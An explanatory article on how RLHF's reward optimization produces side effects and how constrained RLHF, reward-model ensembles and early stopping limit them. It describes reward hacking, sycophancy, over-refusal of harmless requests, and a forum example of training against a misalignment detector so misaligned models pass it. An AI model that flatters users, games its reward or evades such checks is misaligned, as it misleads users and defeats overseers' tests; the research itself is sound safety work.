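# Constrained RLHF, reward ensembles and early stopping as limits on the side effects of preference optimization

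## How optimizing a learned reward changes behavior nobody scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

The reward model gives each answer a single score, and training to raise that score also strengthens whatever traits tend to accompany high scores. Answers often get longer. They may also agree with the user more, even when the user is wrong (sycophancy), and vary less from one attempt to the next. Developers can try to limit these side effects by constraining measured quantities during training, combining several reward models, or stopping training early. But a method that protects the overall quality of answers may not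 prevent each of these side effects, so showing that it does requires separate evidence.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the process into three steps. First, the developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, usually because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has trained it to imitate example answers. Second, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. Third, during reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of later ones, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

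Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The pairs don't record why annotators chose as they did, so if the longer response won most of the time, a reward that rises with length will fit the data fairly well.

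The language model under training goes by the name of policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses. Its training objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, π₀ is the policy at the start, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π, in units called nats. A policy that drops half of its old responses, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest has moved log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses and may score unfamiliar ones badly. According to Lambert, it was still the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026.

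This objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its responses, and the flattering ones score half a point higher, all else equal. With β = 1, the ideal tuned policy flatters 29 percent of the time. With β = 0.25, it flatters 65 percent of the time, though its KL divergence from the original policy is still less than half a nat. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the general case, in which stronger optimization makes any trait that is overrepresented among high-reward responses more common.

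### Best-of-n and the KL budget

A developer can also pursue a reward without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the original ones, and the usual formula for the distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 12,500 it is about 8.4. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so the compute required grows quickly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed roughly 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model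 always gave the same answer, picking the best of 16 copies would change nothing, and the divergence would be zero.

KL is a useful measure of optimization strength, meaning how hard the developer pursues the reward, but only within one method. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Coste and colleagues stopped best-of-n at 8.4 nats, while their plots for reinforcement learning run to 150, though they calculated KL differently for the two methods.

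### The gold-reward experiment

To find where a rising reward stops meaning better answers, researchers have to know the true quality of the answers at many stages of optimization, and asking people each time costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. The researchers used those labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

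The gold reward and the proxy's score both rose at first. Then the gold reward fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which is overoptimization. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

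Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves bent down later. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization and peaked at almost the same KL as smaller ones. At a given KL from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL, so whether the penalty does more than early stopping is probably best treated as an open question.

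*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The experiments closely fit the predicted dependence on M. Collecting ten times as much preference data therefore allows only about 2.3 more nats of safe optimization.

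### A better score and a worse habit

All of these curves track only overall quality, as scored by the gold model. Gao and colleagues did use one particular behavior, answer length, as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after more words stopped helping. They mention that other experiments produced very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. The 2022 curves don't report length, however, and it can't be inferred from them.

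Lambert distinguishes reward overoptimization, where the reward model's score improves while actual quality declines, from what he calls qualitative degradation, where a model becomes verbose, sycophantic or rigid without any measurable exploitation of the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes verbosity and sycophancy to compressing many human criteria into one number. In its account, surface features associated with approval survive the compression, and optimization amplifies them.

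Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of the gold-reward setup that it treats the labels as the truth. If annotators tend to prefer flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too. Gold reward and sycophancy can then rise together, with no peak in gold reward to reveal the problem.

Controlling a side effect such as response length doesn't guarantee quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

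### Three ways to limit the optimization

In constrained RLHF, the developer picks a quantity and a threshold, such as an average length below 200 tokens, and training maximizes the reward within that limit. The algorithm usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that it adjusts during training. The weight rises while the average length is over the limit, which increases the penalty for excess length, and shrinks toward zero once the average is back under it. The developer can also set a threshold for a reward at its proxy point, the value beyond which raising that reward further lowers true quality. A constraint lets the developer target a specific side effect, but it doesn't limit side effects that nobody thought to measure.

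A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, often with a deduction where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds. The models are meant to make different errors, so that a response that exploits one model's error gets a lower score from the others. The ensemble doesn't correct errors that all five share. If the annotators favored long answers, all five models will probably score long answers highly, and there will be no disagreement to penalize.

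Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged but limits how long the model is optimized against it. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, tracks some signal across them, and ends the run or returns to an earlier checkpoint when the signal worsens. Outside an experiment there is no gold reward to track, so the result depends heavily on the choice of signal. Stopping earlier reduces side effects but also gives up reward. If sycophancy rises from the first hundred steps, every checkpoint with a higher score is also more sycophantic, and the developer can only choose how much sycophancy to accept in exchange for reward.

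### Watching a metric and training on it

A constraint and a stopping rule can use the same side-effect metric, such as the proportion of false statements that a model endorses. Only the constraint makes the metric part of the training objective, so every update under the constraint also optimizes the metric.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of the difference between filtering models with a test and training against it. Suppose one training attempt in ten yields an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models without the test and discards those that fail it, Bayes' rule implies that half of the ones that pass are aligned, because aligned and misaligned models that pass each make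 up 9 percent of all attempts. Now suppose the developer puts the test into the training loss, and a small change to the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass. Misaligned models will then pass too, and the share of aligned ones is probably back near 10 percent, though the post presents this figure as a guess about how training behaves.

Readers objected that real training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so the test has fewer differences to detect. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp division. It argues that some metrics are better held in reserve and others are better used in training, and that what the developer leaves out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards.

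How well a constraint limits a side effect depends largely on how closely its metric matches the behavior. A token count measures length directly, so a policy can satisfy a token limit only by writing shorter responses, though it can drop useful content in the process. A sycophancy classifier is easier to get around, because training against it could produce agreement in wording that the classifier misses. A constraint on sycophancy therefore needs a second measurement that was not used in training. Stopping rules also need one, though less urgently, because a developer who picks the best of fifty checkpoints on some metric selects partly for luck on that metric.

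### Measurement, baseline and strength

Anyone judging one of these methods needs to know whether the experimenters measured the side effect itself, what they compared it with, and how far they had optimized the reward by that point.

Whether preference training appears to increase sycophancy can depend on the baseline. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, SmolLM3 scored 41.2 percent as a raw text predictor, 76.6 after SFT and 74.2 after preference training. Comparing only the raw and final models would suggest that preference training made SmolLM3 more sycophantic, but the increase came during SFT, and preference training then lowered the score slightly. Across three models and three benchmarks, the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine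 cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports instead that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at the preference stage. Fine-tuning the same SFT checkpoint on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between good and bad responses seems to matter. The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Yang and colleagues also measured a rise of about 2 to 4 points at OLMo 3's preference stage on all three benchmarks. The natural baselines for a method that limits preference optimization are the checkpoint where that optimization began and an otherwise identical run without the limit.

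*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is a good example of how to report these changes. It tracks sycophancy, scored on a scale from 0 to 6, over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in 40 runs that emphasize or suppress particular values, and compares them with a neutral run at the same step. At the end, the neutral run scored 2.61. All 20 runs that suppressed values scored lower, and 19 of the 20 that emphasized values scored higher, but for 38 of the 40 the uncertainty range overlapped the neutral run's.

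Optimization strength is the easiest of these to overlook. A run that barely changes the policy will show little added sycophancy or length under any method, and this will be wrongly attributed to the limit. A fair comparison matches the runs with and without the limit on reward gained or, within a single optimization method, on KL.

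## Constrained RLHF with proxy-point thresholds

Developers often combine several simpler rewards, each scoring one aspect of a response, into a sum with fixed weights. The best weights depend on how long training lasts, and the component rewards stop being useful at different points, so no single stopping time suits them all. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead gave each reward its own limit, called a proxy point, which they set by estimating the value at which that reward stops being useful. They then trained the policy to bring each reward up to its proxy point and hold it there.

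### Two rewards and six metrics

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a set of transcribed conversations between people. They split the transcripts into about 35,000 training examples. Given a snippet of conversation, the model generated the next utterance.

Two rewards, METEOR and intent, compared the model's reply with what the person in the transcript had said next. METEOR measures overlap in wording, with credit for synonyms. The intent reward used a classifier that sorts utterances into kinds, such as informing, questioning and directing. A reply scored 1 if it was the same kind as the real reply and 0 otherwise, so an average intent score of 0.48 means 48 percent of replies matched. Neither reward was a model trained on human comparisons, so the experiment tests the optimization part of RLHF without the human feedback.

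To stand in for true quality, the researchers averaged six other automatic metrics. BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2 are lexical metrics, which count word sequences that the reply shares with the real one. The other three were meant to capture diversity: unique-3 counts three-word sequences that occur only once, vocab_size-3 counts all the different three-word sequences, and max_pred_length is the length of the longest reply. After rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1, they computed

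evaluation score = ½ (mean of the lexical metrics + mean of the diversity metrics)

Moskovitz and colleagues picked this mixture because both rewards could be overoptimized against it. They did not intend it as a model of human preferences.

### Finding the proxy points

They first trained the policy on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. With either reward, the evaluation score rose to a peak and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The reward's value when the evaluation score peaked was a first estimate of its proxy point.

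The researchers then pooled the measurements from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the METEOR and intent scores. They masked the regions with little data and took the highest remaining point, which gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The procedure involves some guesswork, because the surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients, and none of the runs had reached its maximum.

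The joint proxy point differed from the two that the researchers had found separately, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose quality is highest when two rewards, x and y, both equal 1, and falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on x alone raises y half as fast, y is only 0.5 when x reaches 1. Further training still improves quality, because the gain from raising y outweighs the loss from overshooting on x. Quality peaks at x = 1.2, so a developer who looked only at x would set its threshold 20 percent too high. If y rose twice as fast as x, quality would peak at x = 0.6, and the threshold would be 40 percent too low.

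### The objective and its multipliers

A constrained problem of this kind has the form

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

where vᵢ is the policy's average score on reward i, θᵢ is the threshold for that reward, and v₀ is whatever the developer wants to maximize within the constraints. For v₀ the researchers proposed the negative of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy then changes as little as it can while still reaching the thresholds.

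The standard way to solve the problem is to fold the constraints into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Training raises L by changing the policy and lowers it by changing the multipliers μᵢ. In its simplest form, the multiplier update is

μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ))

where η is a step size, so each weight changes in proportion to the shortfall. Much ordinary RLHF already includes one constraint like this. A common recipe raises the KL penalty whenever the policy drifts past a target divergence and lowers it again afterwards, so the KL coefficient acts as a Lagrange multiplier. The PPO baseline in this experiment had such a target, of 0.5.

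Unbounded multipliers made training unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues squashed each one into a weight wᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1 for inequality constraints and between −1 and 1 for equality constraints. Each policy update gives reward i the weight wᵢ and the KL term the weight N − Σwᵢ. If the policy cannot reach the thresholds, every wᵢ rises to 1, the KL term's weight drops to zero, and nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. They also used very little momentum in the multiplier updates, because with more, the weights stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint.

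### A run below, at and above the threshold

The numbers below are invented, but they follow these rules for a single reward with an equality constraint at 0.48. The weight starts at 0.20, and each update adds five times the shortfall.

| Average intent score | Shortfall | New weight on intent | New weight on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
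| 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

While the intent score is below 0.48, the weight on intent grows and the policy update mostly raises that score. The weight stops growing when the score reaches 0.48, but it is still 0.75, so the score overshoots. The weight takes several more updates to come down. By the last row it is negative, so training lowers the intent score. Under an inequality constraint, the weight would stop at zero, and only the KL term would pull the score back. If the run settles, it settles at the weight where the upward pull of the reward and the backward pull of the KL term cancel at a score of 0.48.

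### Floors, targets and ceilings

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the thresholds.

| Method | What training maximizes | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | At least the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | Equal to the threshold |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the rewards | At most the threshold |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distance from the thresholds | None |

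In µ-PPO, a reward's weight can fall to zero once the reward passes its floor, but training on the other reward may still push that reward higher. The equality constraint in ξ-PPO addresses this by letting the weight go negative. In theory, a floor on reward with KL as the objective also has the same solution as ordinary RLHF at some fixed KL penalty, so µ-PPO's contribution is a way to find the weights.

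PPO-SAT has no multipliers, so the developer has to choose the weights by hand, as in ordinary PPO. Its squared penalty may also slightly favor replies with mismatched intent. The target of 0.48 is meant for an average, but the formula suggests that the penalty applies to each reply separately, and a single reply can only score 0 or 1. A match would then get a penalty of 0.52², or about 0.27, and a mismatch would get 0.48², or about 0.23.

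### Results over 128,000 steps

The researchers ran each method with five random seeds, for 128,000 steps per run (100 rounds of 1,280). ξ-PPO and µ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Finding the proxy points had taken ten runs, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten preliminary runs per method.

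The constraints worked roughly as intended. ξ-PPO ended close to both thresholds. µ-PPO reached both but went on to exceed the one for intent, which may be why it performed slightly worse.

The developer tunes fixed weights for one training length, so longer training is a good test of what the constraints add. The researchers ran PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, and the constrained runs' evaluation scores stayed steadier. This is the paper's best evidence that thresholds guard against overoptimization rather than just selecting good weights.

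The thresholds have to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10 percent made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower score. Raising them by 10 percent made training ignore the KL term and push the rewards past the point where they were useful, which lowered the score. For the intent reward, the lowered, original and raised thresholds were 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53. Proxy points found jointly also worked better than those found for each reward separately.

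These comparisons match the runs on training steps, not KL divergence. ξ-PPO minimizes KL by design, so part of its advantage could come from staying closer to the starting policy. A well-chosen earlier checkpoint of the PPO run might also achieve this.

### Why the ceilings oscillated

All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. Its objective raises the same rewards that its constraints limit. While a reward is below its threshold, training pushes it up. Once the reward exceeds the threshold, the multiplier starts to grow, but the reward starts to fall only when the multiplier outweighs the reward's own coefficient in the objective, and by then the overshoot is large. The multiplier then stays high for a while after the reward has fallen back. In an example run from the paper's appendix, both the multipliers and the rewards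 swing widely throughout training. These swings are not visible in the curves averaged over five seeds, where All-PPO's rewards stay steadily below both thresholds.

This reflects a weakness in the theory. For the updates described above, the usual proofs show that the average of all the policies visited during training approaches the solution. They don't show that the last policy does, yet developers release a single checkpoint, usually the last. Even the average can converge slowly. In one bound that Moskovitz and colleagues cite, the constraint violation shrinks with the fourth root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes sixteen times as many iterations.

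Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a simple case in which the last step never arrives. Let one side choose x to raise the product xy while the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

The two variables circle the solution in a widening spiral, because each pair of updates multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1. For α = 0.1, the distance grows by only half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times what it was at the start.

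The remedy, called an optimistic method, adjusts each update in anticipation of the next one. In the paper's implementation, the multiplier moves by 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current violation and gₜ₋₁ the previous one. If the shortfall was 0.08 at the last update and is 0.05 now, the multiplier moves as if the shortfall were 0.02. The weight therefore stops growing before the policy reaches the threshold, unlike in the invented example.

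Li and colleagues prove that with this correction the final policy converges to the solution, provided that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, the rewards are bounded and the starting policy gives every response a nonzero probability. A neural network can only approximate the ideal updates, so its final policy ends up within a distance of the solution that depends on the size of the approximation errors. They also tested the optimistic and standard methods on a toy problem with two possible responses, in which the better-rewarded one may have a probability of at most 0.3, and only the optimistic method converged to the solution.

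Their experiment with a language model is less conclusive. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness, and deliberately used step sizes large enough to destabilize the standard method. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, while the standard version became less safe. This shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but not how often a carefully tuned run would need it. The scores also came from the same kind of learned reward and safety models that guided training, so they can't be used to detect overoptimization.

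Another way to avoid the cycling is to keep the multiplier fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a fixed multiple of max(violation, 0), a penalty that is zero whenever the policy respects the threshold. The policy then doesn't have to keep adjusting to a changing multiplier, but the developer has to choose a multiplier large enough to enforce the threshold.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group, dividing by the spread of scores within it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the developer adds up the rewards before this division, the multiplier on each constraint changes the effective weight of all the other rewards. If a main reward and one constraint are uncorrelated and equally spread, the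 main reward keeps 71 percent of its original weight when the constraint's multiplier is 1, but only 32 percent when it is 3. Normalizing each reward before adding them up avoids the shared divisor.

### Searching for thresholds within one run

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the proxy points before they could begin the constrained run. They also tried to find the points during a single run with the Nelder-Mead method, a search procedure that uses a function's values but not its slope.

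With two rewards, the method keeps a triangle whose corners are pairs of thresholds. For each corner, ξ-PPO trains the model until it reaches those thresholds, and the researchers measure its evaluation score. The method then replaces the worst corner with its mirror image on the far side of the other two. If the new corner scores very well, the method tries a point further in the same direction. If it scores badly, the method tries a point closer in or shrinks the whole triangle. The researchers started the triangle near GPT-2's initial scores because random thresholds were often combinations the model couldn't reach. They also limited training on each pair to at most an eighth of the run.

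This search scored well with 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten full-length preliminary runs plus a final ξ-PPO run. It found the best point on the fitted surface in one example but stopped at a lower peak in another. The researchers caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may well have already contained a decent pair. With ten rewards instead of two, the search would have to cover a far larger space, and this experiment doesn't show how well it would do.

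Both ways of finding thresholds also need repeated access to the true score. In this experiment, this was easy because a program computed the score. In practice, the developer would have to pause training and ask people to rate the responses.

### What the evaluation score can hide

The result is an improvement in one overall evaluation score. That score is the average of a lexical component and a diversity component, so it can rise while diversity falls. For example, if the lexical component rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and the diversity component fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the evaluation score would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. The paper's appendix plots several metrics individually, but not the three that make up the diversity component. Moskovitz and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether constraints can prevent a collapse in the variety of outputs.

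The diversity half of the score also rises with the length of the longest reply, so a method could score higher by making replies longer. The experiment doesn't measure sycophancy, because the rewards compare each reply with a transcript and the conversations weren't chosen to include false claims that the model might endorse.

It is also unclear how well results from such a weak model generalize. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, a speaker complains of a sore throat and a headache. The µ-PPO model's reply was a question about what was wrong with the speaker's food. The ξ-PPO model's reply contained a sensible question about a fever, but also an answer to that question.

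### A retest with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested ξ-PPO under conditions closer to ordinary RLHF. They tuned Alpaca-7B against a single learned reward model. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the training data for three proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. To find the proxy point, they ran unconstrained PPO several times, noted the proxy score at which the gold reward peaked in each run, and kept the most conservative value.

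The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Very different policies can earn the same average proxy reward, so the policy can change while that reward stays constant. Dai and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better in 76 percent of cases when the responses were made up of word choices supported by the reward model's training data, but in only 58 percent when they included unsupported choices. This is a likely reason why the differences between policies matter, since a policy could drift from the first kind of response toward the second without any change in the proxy reward.

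Ordinary PPO drove response length toward the maximum the model was allowed to generate. Under constrained PPO, length varied unpredictably, more than under any other method tested. Limiting the reward thus did not reliably control length, and a developer who wants to control it would have to constrain the token count itself.

This comparison calls for some caution because Dai and colleagues were testing ξ-PPO against their own method, which penalizes the unsupported word choices directly. They also used only one reward, so the multipliers had nothing to balance, although balancing rewards is much of ξ-PPO's purpose. They replaced the smooth squashing of the multiplier with simple clipping because the original version reacted too slowly in their shorter runs.

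Learned rewards have a problem that METEOR doesn't. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but it can move the average reward from well below a threshold to well above it. A threshold therefore applies to only one reward model, and the developer has to find it again after retraining that model. Alternatively, the developer can set the threshold relative to the starting policy, for example by requiring an average reward two points higher than that policy's. Latham and Moharrami's guarantees, like the constraints in all of these papers, concern averages over prompts. An average intent score of 0.48 could mean a 96 percent match on half the prompts and no match on the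 rest.

### Capping the features behind a side effect

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, constrain something closer to the side effect itself. They start from a model that RLHF has already tuned and try to repair it. To reconstruct what the tuning rewarded, they train a new reward model to tell the tuned model's responses from the original model's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activations into more interpretable parts, then splits this reward into the contributions of many features. They flag every feature that contributes unusually much, by more than two standard deviations, on a small set of responses known to exploit the reward. For a model with a length problem, they flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

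Further training maximizes the reward from the remaining features, while the total contribution of the flagged ones must stay under a cap, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original level. The multiplier update is the familiar one:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(contribution of flagged features − cap))

This is a ceiling, as in All-PPO, but the objective no longer includes the capped quantity, so the objective and the ceiling don't conflict in the same way.

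Beigi and colleagues measured length and refusals separately from the features they capped:

| Method | Gold reward | Longer and worse | Wins at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy reward | 3.52 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Fixed penalty on flagged features | 4.38 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Cap on flagged features | 4.35 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

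The second column shows how often a response was both longer and of lower quality than an alternative. The cap cut this rate by nearly two thirds without lowering the gold reward. This is direct evidence about a side effect, which the 2023 experiment doesn't provide. But a fixed penalty on the same features did about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the right features. The multiplier mainly removes the need to tune the size of the penalty.

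The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the bad behavior, so someone must already have noticed it. Beigi and colleagues name sycophancy as a typical case of reward hacking, but they tested the method only in a simulated gold-reward setup and on excess length and excess caution. Finding out whether a constraint can limit sycophancy would require experiments that measure and cap it directly.

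## Reward-model ensembles in a simulated test

A developer has to know roughly where a reward stops being useful to set a proxy point. With a reward ensemble, the developer doesn't need that estimate, because disagreement among the ensemble's members serves as the warning. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a gold-reward simulation like the one by Gao and colleagues.

### Five reward models from one dataset

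The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, whose developers had trained it on human preferences. A fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers also made a second version of the dataset with 25 percent of the labels wrong.

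The five proxy reward models all trained on this data and differed only in their random seed. The seed set the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which computes the score. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and some used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

The five reward models differed in how prone they were to overoptimization, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted this poorly. In one set of best-of-n runs, the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer could not have avoided the problem just by choosing the model that best predicted preferences.

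### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the k scores for a response into one reward:

mean: R = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

worst-case: R = min Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, five models score two responses to the same prompt:

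| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.38 | −1.0 | 0.66 |
| B | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

The mean favors A because four high scores outweigh one low one. The other two rules favor B, although the uncertainty-weighted score does so only when λ exceeds about 0.13. A's variance is 1.43, nearly all of it due to the fifth model, while B's is 0.004.

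The worst-case rule uses the lowest score that any model gives a response. This prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but a good response gets a low score if even one model underrates it. The scores alone don't show whether the fifth model's low score for A is correct.

Both conservative rules also depend on the models sharing a common scale, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. If the fifth model's scores for this prompt were all 3 points higher, it would still rank B above A, but A would win under all three rules. A's minimum would be 1.8 to B's 1.1, and its uncertainty-weighted score would be 1.97 to B's 1.08.

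### Best-of-n

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong (the paper's abstract gives 70 percent). Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, while taking the ensemble's mean led to overoptimization only with noisy labels.

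These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The win rates look more modest. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's answers higher than a single model's 58.2 percent of the time. The plain mean won 57.8 percent of the time, so by this measure penalizing disagreement added little to the benefit of averaging. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rates were 73.8 percent for the uncertainty-weighted ensemble and 72.3 percent for the plain mean.

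### Reinforcement learning

The penalty for disagreement mattered more under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization while barely reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced gold reward considerably. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its peak. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

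With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean, but rose by only about 20 percent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which a policy trained on the mean drifts toward responses that some of the models overrate, and the rule's penalty on disagreement mostly stops the drift.

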